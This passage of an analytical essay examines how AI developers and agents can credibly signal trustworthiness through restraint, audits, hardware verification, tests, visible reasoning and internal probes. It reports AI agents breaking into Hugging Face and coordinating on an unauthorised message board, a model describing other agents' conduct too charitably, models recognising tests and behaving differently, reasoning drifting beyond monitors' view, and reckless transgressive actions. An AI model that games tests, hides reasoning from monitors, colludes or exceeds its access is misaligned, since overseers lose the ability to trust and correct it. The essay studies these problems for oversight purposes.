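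Meanwhile, an Anthropic mathematician used one of the unreleased models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mills also attributes some of the industry's worst safety incidents to unreleased models, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost to itself. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

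Internal use changes what observers can infer about a developer that withholds a model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting "closing the loop", in which AI systems help to build better ones, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. A model can contribute to that without being sold. Suppose releasing a model would bring in $10 billion, but rivals would learn from it. Their progress would do $4 billion of harm to a developer that wants steady profits and $9 billion to one that wants an unbeatable lead. Withholding the model would then cost the first developer $6 billion and the second only $1 billion, so this kind of restraint is cheaper for the more dangerous developer.

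Limits on internal use would be more informative, because they would slow the research that a reckless developer most wants to speed up, but they are also much harder to see from outside. What Mills reports about internal use came mostly from employees speaking without their companies' approval. In the terms used for animal signals, this information is closer to a cue than to a signal, which makes it harder to dismiss as marketing. The employees may still have their own aims, such as putting pressure on their executives, whom some of them expect to put profits ahead of safety.

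### Removing the option

A company that withholds a model still has it on its servers and can release it the following month. Patell and Guest contrast costly signals with what they call foreclosure guarantees, acts that make it difficult or impossible to do what others fear later on. They consider a case in which the United States might gain overwhelming power through AI and wants to reassure rivals that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. If it cannot reassure them, they might attack first.

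Suppose that peaceful development of AI is worth 10 to the country and an attack by a rival would leave it with −20. Suppose also that dominating its rivals would be worth 100 to an aggressive government but only 5 to a restrained one, which would therefore choose peace. The table shows the outcome for each government if the rival believed its reassurance.

| Reassurance | Restrained government | Aggressive government that keeps its word | Aggressive government that breaks its word |
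|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 25 | −15 | −15 | 75 |
| Puts 50 in escrow | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Puts 95 in escrow | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Removes the option to dominate | 10 | 10 | Impossible |

A restrained government would spend up to 30 to prevent the attack, but an aggressive one would spend up to 120 because it would also gain the chance to dominate later. No amount of spending can therefore tell them apart. Patell and Guest draw the same conclusion about instalment costs, since an aggressive government would go on paying until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

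Escrow is a reducible cost that works like the deposit for a performance bond. An aggressive government still gains by breaking its word with 50 in escrow but not with 95, so at 95 the rival no longer needs to know which kind of government it faces. In practice the amount might have to be enormous, and a country made rich by AI might not mind losing a sum that had seemed vast when it paid. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips instead of money. The country could keep many of its chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the country broke its word. Patell and Guest acknowledge that a country with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force.

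The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants trust now so it can exploit a lead later. Its safety budget, system cards and the sales it gives up by waiting all resemble the first row of the table.

Anthropic's governance goes slightly further by giving other people a say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. But the founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The people who might be tempted to abandon restraint can therefore still do so. Mowshowitz also reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

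To remove the option altogether, a developer would have to make sure that its models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that they would refuse to use them whoever gave the order. Deleting a dangerous model would not be enough if the developer still had the data, the methods and the chips to train it again. Patell and Guest identify several other obstacles:

- Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and people with access to its weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse.
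- A model without any obviously dangerous ability could still help to invent a technology that is dangerous in itself.
- A safe model might help to build an unsafe successor. Preventing this might mean fixing some of a model's aims permanently, but developers may need to change those aims if they turn out to be mistaken.

A guarantee may not have to be perfect. Patell and Guest point out that rivals are unsure whether AI will bring overwhelming power, and that they may need reassurance only until they catch up. Several partial measures together could therefore be enough, even if none would convince a rival that was certain of the danger.

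Foreclosure also requires evidence that a costly signal doesn't need. Anyone can see that a company has delayed a product, but no one can directly see that a model lacks an ability. An outsider would have to confirm that the developer's known models cannot do the dangerous thing and that the developer has no other powerful models that outsiders don't know about.

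## Audits and technical verification of AI developers

Outsiders can learn what a developer's models can do, and whether it has undisclosed ones, only by looking inside the company or relying on someone who has. The usual method is an audit, in which an independent party checks the developer's claims against evidence the public cannot see. The developer usually pays for the audit, but the fee is not what makes it informative.

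Suppose half of all developers are careful, and an auditor passes 95% of careful developers and 10% of careless ones. A pass then raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to about 90%. If the auditor is lenient and passes 80% of careless developers, a pass raises the chance to only 54%. These figures are the same whether the audit costs $50,000 or $50 million. An audit that no careless developer could pass would be an index signal, which cannot be faked, just as a small spider cannot pluck a web the way a larger one does.

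### Why silence should be bad news, and often isn't

If AI developers can easily prove their claims, they may do so without being forced. Sanford Grossman made the general argument in his 1981 paper on warranties, and Paul Milgrom made it in *Good News and Bad News* the same year. Economists call this voluntary disclosure unravelling.

Suppose a free, accurate audit gives each developer a safety score from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. Each developer can publish its score or keep it private. Customers value a developer according to the score they expect it to have.

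1. If nobody publishes, customers expect a score of 50 from everyone, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing.
2. The developers that are still silent now average 25, so those between 25 and 50 gain by publishing too.
3. The silent average falls to 12.5, the developers above that publish, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain.

Customers can then treat silence as an admission.

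An audit fee stops this process early. Suppose the fee is worth 10 points of customers' esteem. A developer with a score of 20 would net 10 points by publishing. It would get the same 10 by staying silent, because that is the average score of developers between 0 and 20. Developers below 20 therefore do better by staying silent. If the fee is worth 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, and at 50 points nobody publishes. A higher fee leads more developers to withhold their scores without making the published scores any more believable.

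Audits also put a developer's trade secrets at risk, because an auditor who sees its training methods might leak them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This reduces the risk to developers, but the public sees only the conclusions and has to trust the auditor more.

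Silence is also harder to interpret if some developers cannot get an audit. Suppose audits are free but half of all developers cannot find an auditor, and customers don't know which half. A developer with a score below about 41 then does better by staying silent, because customers can't distinguish it from one that couldn't find an auditor. AI auditors are still scarce enough for customers to find that explanation plausible.

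Vague standards let a developer choose a flattering test. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that it is hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know, and that there is little agreement about the main risks. Some standards are also secret, so outsiders cannot tell what passing a test means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported in August that critics wanted the US government to publish its rulebook for AI models.

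Finally, unravelling depends on customers or governments penalising developers that stay silent. Anthropic's customers, for example, do not seem to have punished it much for dropping its promise to pause. If a better score doesn't bring in more business, even the safest developer has no commercial reason to publish it.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on clients for future work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly emissions audit. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. The state recertified audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off any that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper sampling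 at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of these at random and changed the rules for them in four ways:

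- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-measured emissions at a sample of plants under the old rules. The first two rows of the table cover fine particles from boilers, and "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

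| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particle limit, while the engineers put the figure at 59%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not just from better auditors.

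The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues expect them to reinforce one another. For example, if engineers re-measured the readings but plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get work. The method also relied on instruments that could measure what an auditor should have found. Inspectors can re-run a test of an AI model, but they have no instrument for measuring whether a company's managers listen to warnings.

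### AI audits in 2026

At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of AI models had the same access as ordinary users. A few could see a model's reasoning or a company's internal documents, usually under a private contract. Developers had a large say in when these assessments happened, what they covered and what the evaluators published. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Most evaluators tested a model at a single point in time and did not examine how the company made decisions.

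This is close to Gujarat's old rules, and the small number of leading developers makes the problem worse because an auditor that offends one of them may lose a large share of its business. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much an audit can establish.

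| Level | What the audit involves | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A limited period spent on a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a full range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
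| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A first-level audit can expose a careless but honest developer, while one willing to deceive its auditor might still pass. Other signals also fail to exclude deceptive developers.

The proposal would also make findings expire when the facts behind them change, since a model update can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of passing any one audit, but can try five auditors and publish only a passing result. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, its chance of passing at least one audit is 41%. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

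Many of the people promoting audits have a stake in them. Brundage runs AVERI, an institute that advocates AI auditing. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance alongside audits, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage takes the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability.

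In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of large frontier AI developers (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Similar laws in California and New York do not require them. The Illinois act includes provisions to ensure that auditors are independent, experienced and able to see all the material they need (DLA Piper, 2026). Once every large developer must be audited, having an audit is no longer evidence of care, but the result still can be.

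DLA Piper also describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee the audit organisations that large developers hire. In Gujarat's old system, the state likewise certified the auditors and the plants hired them. The draft would probably work better than that system only if the government re-checked a sample of the audits or took the choice of auditor away from developers. OpenAI supports a measure that would require independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, 2026). This is weak evidence of its own care, because the requirement would also bind its rivals.

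The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a system for a high-risk use, such as underwriting loans, goes on the market. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets providers assess their own systems, although Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) calls the assessment external. A voluntary code of practice asks developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have independent evaluators test those models, with some exceptions. These tests are narrower than an audit of the company.

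Governments also test models themselves. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A government laboratory doesn't need a developer's fees, but under a voluntary agreement it needs the developer's cooperation.

In December 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company could keep its pledge by signing a contract with a lenient auditor.

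### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to carry out an unusually deep outside investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

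The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and private reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Evaluators with ordinary access to OpenAI's models could not have learned this.

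METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

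OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general terms of the engagement. To limit the harm, METR arranged to state at the top whether OpenAI had made any important removals that the text did not acknowledge, and it stated that OpenAI had made none. This is a small case of unravelling, because readers could have treated a missing statement as bad news.

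OpenAI chose which records to hand over, so the investigators tested whether the records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the records for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in the records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. If OpenAI had withheld a large batch of records, many of the sampled messages would have had no matching agent. OpenAI supplied both the records and the board data, so the check could have missed anything deleted from both.

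The volume of material also weakened the investigation, because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made up about 5% of the attackers. They caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that the investigation was not independent in any sense, since METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. An auditor can have this incentive even without taking a fee. METR acknowledged part of this problem. Its investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

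The comment goes too far, because the report contains a great deal that embarrasses OpenAI, and METR told readers about the report's limits. But the investigation is only modest evidence of OpenAI's openness, since the break-in was already public and refusing an investigation would not have kept it quiet. Inviting investigators to examine an incident that nobody outside the company had heard of would be stronger evidence.

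### What inspections, chips and cryptography can prove

Some facts about a developer can be checked with less reliance on an auditor's judgement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check on one another, many of which would also work for companies. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves unproved | Who could fake it | Readiness |
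|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | The declared chips are where their owner says they are | What the chips are doing, and whether there are others | An owner with smuggled chips | Usable now, if the owner allows access |
| Accounting for computing power | Too little unexplained computing time remains for a large training run | What smaller runs produce, and how people use finished models | An owner that hides chips or falsifies records | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
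| Tamper-resistant chips | A chip did only the kind of work its rules allow | Whether the allowed work is safe | Anyone who can defeat the seal | Under two years away for one design, by a 2024 estimate |
| Secure hardware that attests to what it ran | The model under test is the model in use | Whether the test is any good, and whether there are other models | Anyone who can extract the hardware's secret key | On sale, but open to physical attack |
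| Cryptographic proof | A particular model produced a particular output | Whether the model is safe, and whether there are others | Nobody, if the mathematics and software are sound | Slow for large models as of 2024 |

Inspection is the least technical method. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Brundage points to precedents in arms control: rival countries have inspected each other's nuclear weapon sites, and inspectors routinely visit chemical factories without exposing their trade secrets. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and a developer could spread training across many small sites.

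A chip's location could also be checked by timing its replies to servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than this limit. As with the stag's roar, however, physical limits constrain only part of the process. The server recognises the chip by a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have a different device answer from somewhere else. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional location software based on these response times.

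Knowing where chips are does not show what they are doing, so a data centre keeps a record of each chip's work and a verifier re-runs a sample to see whether the results match. For example, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year. If a forbidden training run uses 100 million of those hours and the owner passes it off as permitted work, about 11% of the records are false. A verifier who re-runs 40 randomly chosen pieces of work of equal size then has a 99% chance of finding at least one false record.

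The owner may be unable to document all of its work, but it only has to account for enough chip-hours to rule out a forbidden run. In this example, that is about 89% of them, or 94% if better methods halve the computing power that such a run needs. The verifier must also see the owner's code and data to re-run any of the work, so both sides need a data centre that they trust to keep the code and data secret. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult to achieve.

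A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group can answer users' questions while sending out very little data, but groups that train a model together have to exchange far more. A million words take up about 6 megabytes, while one full set of updates to a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes. Sending those updates over a connection of 10 megabytes per second would take more than two days. Developers are finding ways to train with less communication, so the limit might have to tighten over time.

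Tamper-resistant hardware would build such rules into the equipment. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory and controls which other chips it can communicate with. A sealed case destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. A verifier could then compare the snapshots with the work the owner declared.

Secure hardware already on the market can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the exact code and model. An evaluator can use this statement to confirm that a developer is not submitting a safe model for testing while selling a different one. However, anyone who obtains the signing key can forge the statement. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from servers using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker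 needs physical access to the machine, which a developer has if it owns the data centre.

A cryptographic proof lets others check which model produced an answer without trusting the machine that ran it. The developer first publishes a short code, computed from its model's weights, that commits it to those weights. It can later prove that a given answer came from the same weights. Neither step reveals the weights, but producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading developers. Proving a whole training run this way would be much harder, so re-running samples of the training is more practical.

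### From facts about computers to restraint

These methods establish which model a company is running or how much computing power it has used. To believe a claim of restraint, outsiders also have to know what the company's models can do, what its staff use them for, and whether any of this will change.

Evaluators can use secure hardware to confirm that they have the right model, but the evaluation itself may be poor. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages. A passing result can also be misleading. Brundage gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. AI models can sometimes recognise tests too.

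Accounting for computing power helps show that a developer has no other large model in training, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A developer might make a dangerous model with a smaller training run, or by further training an existing model. Limits on training also don't cover models that already exist, so a company could still use a withheld model to speed up its own research. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and monitoring it closely, which would require much more intrusive access than counting chips.

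Verification also does not reveal why a developer is holding back. A company that has not started a large training run may be cautious, or it may be short of chips. Outsiders who can keep checking may not need to know which, as long as they would find out in time if the company started one. If a forbidden run takes three months and inspectors visit every month, they can discover it at least two months before it finishes. If it takes two weeks, it could start and finish between visits.

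Employees may know a company's plans, which its machines do not record. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for verifying a wide range of claims. Brundage proposes an international system of rewards for exposing false claims, including cases where a developer deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. If 20 people know about a secret training run and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 88%. If AI agents do most of the work and only three people know, the chance falls to 27%.

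## What an AI agent can show about itself

People who give an AI agent a job, and other agents that deal with it, need to predict how it will behave when nobody is checking. Some mechanisms that keep animals and firms honest work badly for AI agents. A sparrow whose bib exaggerates its strength gets attacked and has to live with its injuries. An AI agent that cheats can come back under a new name, or its owner can delete it and start a fresh copy, so a penalty may never affect anything it could deter.

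An AI agent's effort is weak evidence too. A human contractor who writes a careful 5,000-word safety plan spends a day or two on it, which a careless contractor might not do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments a model writes. At that price, the text of an agent's 5,000-word plan costs about 27 cents, whether or not the agent will follow it.

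Agents also have an advantage over peacocks. Whoever holds an agent's code and weights can look inside it and watch many copies of it in different situations, which a peahen can't do with a male. What a tester learns about one copy should apply to any other copy with the same weights, instructions and tools.

### Good behaviour in tests

A tester can study how an agent behaves by tempting it to misbehave, for example by leaving a password where the agent will find it or setting a task that is easier to fake than to finish. Passing is good evidence that an agent is trustworthy only if a badly behaved agent would probably fail. An agent that can tell tests from real use can pass every test, giving up almost nothing, and still misbehave later.

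Suppose half of all agents are trustworthy and never misbehave. The others misbehave in 40% of the cases they take to be real, but never in those they recognise as tests. The table shows how likely an agent is to be trustworthy if it passes 20 tests.

| Share of tests that an untrustworthy agent recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance that an agent with 20 passes is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
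| None | 0.004% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 99% |
| 90% | 44% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% | 52% |

Testing works surprisingly well unless the agent is very good at recognising tests. Running more tests also helps. An untrustworthy agent that recognises 90% of tests would pass a set of 100 only 1.7% of the time. But these figures are correct only if the agent recognises each test independently. If all the tests share a feature that identifies them as tests, an agent that has learned to notice it will pass any number of them.

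Models recognise when they are being tested, and larger models do so better. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal states of 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They found that test recognition follows a power law in model size, which means each doubling in size multiplies recognition by about the same factor.

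Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a substantive choice, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, according to the system card Anthropic released in November 2026. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, as cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The result also matters for the publicly available Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards.

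To get these figures, an investigator reviewed each transcript using tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to something it did. Transcripts where the model seemed to recognise a test but its behaviour didn't depend on that scored lower, so the model may have recognised more than 43% of the tests.

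The figures don't show that the model would have behaved worse in real use. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much test recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might take more risks because it infers that nothing it breaks is real. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that did so could recognise every test without making the results any less reliable.

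*Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives an older figure, from April. That model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The measurement did not cover whether the suspicion affected a choice, so the rise from 29% to 43% is not a trend.

Developers can't easily train away a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a training run in which researchers first removed every example that showed such awareness. The model's awareness rose anyway, although the run was short. Hobbhahn expects the same result for anyone who trains modern models by reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks.

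The alternative is to build better tests. Ivanov, who has published a set of tests meant to be indistinguishable from real use, argues that it doesn't matter if a model always expects tests, as long as it can't tell which situations are tests. A model that suspects it is being tested during real work has the same reason to behave well as it does in a test. This should work best for everyday misconduct, because testers can copy everyday work. A convincing chance to take over a company's data centre is much harder to fake, and developers would most like to know what the model would do in that kind of situation.

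A failed test is usually better evidence than a passed one, because a trustworthy agent has little reason to fail. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The report also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. To argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, Anthropic also relies on experience with earlier models and on how it trained the current ones.

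### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that checking this text for misconduct can be far more effective than watching only what a model does. The text was informative as a cue, just as a sleeper's breath is to a mosquito. Models wrote it because it helped them solve problems, and nothing rewarded them for making it look good to a reader.

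Once people act on a cue, its producer may gain by changing it. In Biernaskie and colleagues' model of birds' tails, the exaggeration of a former cue approaches λσ²/β. λ, σ² and β each have a rough counterpart in written reasoning.

| Term | In a male bird's tail | In an agent's written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| λ | How much a male gains from females' good opinion | How strongly training or selection rewards reasoning that looks safe |
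| σ | How far the tail can depart from the best length for flying before the bird suffers | How far the text can depart from the most useful reasoning before the agent's work suffers |
| β | How much longer the best tail for flying is in a better male | How much the useful reasoning of a well-behaved agent differs from that of a badly behaved one |

When λ is near zero, the text stays close to whatever helps the agent with its task. λ rises if developers start training models to produce reasoning that a monitor rates highly. Less obviously, it can also rise if developers discard models whose reasoning looks bad and build on the rest.

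Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that σ may be small for weapons, because an animal's horns can't become very exaggerated if they still have to work in a fight. A model's written reasoning is similar when the task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. σ grows as models learn to do more without writing out their steps. If λ doubled and σ grew by half, the formula would give 4.5 times as much exaggeration.

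Tail length remains an honest signal even when male birds exaggerate, because better males grow their tails longer still. Written reasoning is different because a transcript can't look more innocent than one with nothing suspicious in it. Once a badly behaved agent can produce such a transcript, a well-behaved agent has no way to do better, just as the best males can't stand out once tails reach a maximum length.

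For a while, the evidence suggested that σ was small. OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer, as one would expect if they needed the text to reason.

Later reports were less encouraging. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a 2026 report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down has grown closely in line with improvements in pretraining.

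The same clean transcript can be strong evidence from one model and weak evidence from another. It is strongest when the developer never rewarded the model for how its reasoning looked and the task was hard enough to need written steps. A reader can judge from the task whether it needed written steps, but must trust the developer, or an auditor who has seen the training records, about what was rewarded.

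### Measurements inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. Researchers can look for patterns in them by giving the model many examples of two kinds, such as tests and real use, and finding a simple formula, called a probe, that tells the two apart from the activations alone. They can also strengthen or weaken the pattern while the model is running, which is called steering.

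Steering is the more informative method because it can show that a pattern affects what the model does. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* used both methods on several open-source reasoning models and found that test awareness significantly changed their safety behaviour, though the effect differed between models. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also described both measuring and inhibiting unspoken test recognition. If a model behaves just as well when researchers suppress this recognition, its good behaviour in tests deserves more trust. If it behaves worse, the size of the change roughly indicates how much the test results overstate its good behaviour.

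Internal readings can also reveal what the written reasoning leaves out. According to *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes on Mythos Preview, patterns linked to rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internal states indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions might have attributed them to incompetence.

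Readings of a model's internal activity are harder to interpret in a single case. A pattern linked to rule-breaking might be active because the model is breaking a rule, or because it is working out whether an action would break one. When misconduct is rare, false alarms can also outnumber correct ones. A probe might correctly flag 90% of the transcripts in which a model is concealing something and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. If the model conceals something in one transcript in a thousand, 100,000 transcripts will produce 90 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones. The probe would still be a good way to choose which transcripts people should read, but only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

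A probe may miss misconduct because researchers build it from examples of the kinds they have thought of, and a model may represent other kinds differently. A probe built for one model also may not work on its successor.

Activations are not an index signal either, because a badly behaved model could fake them. If a developer trains a model until a probe for concealment no longer detects any, the model may have stopped concealing things, or it may be concealing them in a pattern that the probe misses. Internal states are still mostly a cue, and they will stay informative for longer if developers use probes to check models rather than to train them.

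Access to model weights is another limit. Chaudhary and colleagues could study their 15 models because anyone can download them. For the leading closed models, the public mostly sees measurements that the developer made and chose to publish. A favourable result is another claim by an interested party unless an outsider can repeat the measurement.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents could instead inspect each other. *Program Equilibrium* (Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts.

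Take the project that Susan and Roberto share, where each gets 7 if both work and 6 if both slack, while a lone slacker gets 8 and leaves the other with 5. If they do it only once, both slack, whatever they have promised. Now let each of them send a program with this rule:

1. Read the other program.
2. If its text is identical to this one, work.
3. Otherwise, slack.

If Susan and Roberto both send this program, the texts match, both programs work, and each player gets 7. If Susan sends anything else, Roberto's program slacks, and she gets at most 6. Neither gains by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though they will never meet again, and it doesn't need a reputation, a judge or a deposit. Unlike a promise, Susan's program both shows Roberto what she will do and commits her to it.

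The rule is brittle, since an extra space in one program would make both of them slack. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* proposed a kind of program that doesn't require the two programs to be identical, or even similar. With a small probability, say 10%, it simply works. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it, and copies what the other program does. When two of these meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after ten steps on average, and both programs always end up working. If a program always slacks, its partner works only 10% of the time, so the slacker gets 6.2 on average instead of 7.

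Mutual inspection is much harder for agents built on language models. Their behaviour depends on their instructions, their tools, the text they read and billions of weights that nobody can read like a ten-line rule. Two agents could compare files to check whether they are exact copies. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different instructions, so agents that trusted only exact copies would turn down most business.

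Each side also needs proof that the code it read is the code that will run, and that nobody will replace it afterwards. Full inspection also reveals secrets. For example, a seller who can read a buyer's instructions will learn the highest price the buyer would accept.

Simulating an agent avoids some of the difficulty of reading its weights, but it has the same weakness as testing. An agent that could tell a simulation from a real deal could cooperate in the simulation and then cheat in the deal. Oesterheld's program works because the simulated opponent receives exactly the information that the real one would.

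### Collateral, names and proof of what is running

People are now building agent protocols that rely on simpler evidence. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six kinds of evidence, which correspond closely to mechanisms that economists and biologists already knew.

| Hu and Rong's term | What the agent relies on | Nearest equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Its own description of itself | Cheap talk | Nobody has checked it |
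| Brief | A credential, usually signed by a third party | An audit certificate | The issuer may be careless, or the credential out of date |
| Reputation | Ratings from past partners | A firm's good name | False ratings and new identities |
| Stake | Collateral that it loses for misconduct | A performance bond | Someone has to detect the misconduct |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what it ran | An index signal | What it ran may still be harmful |
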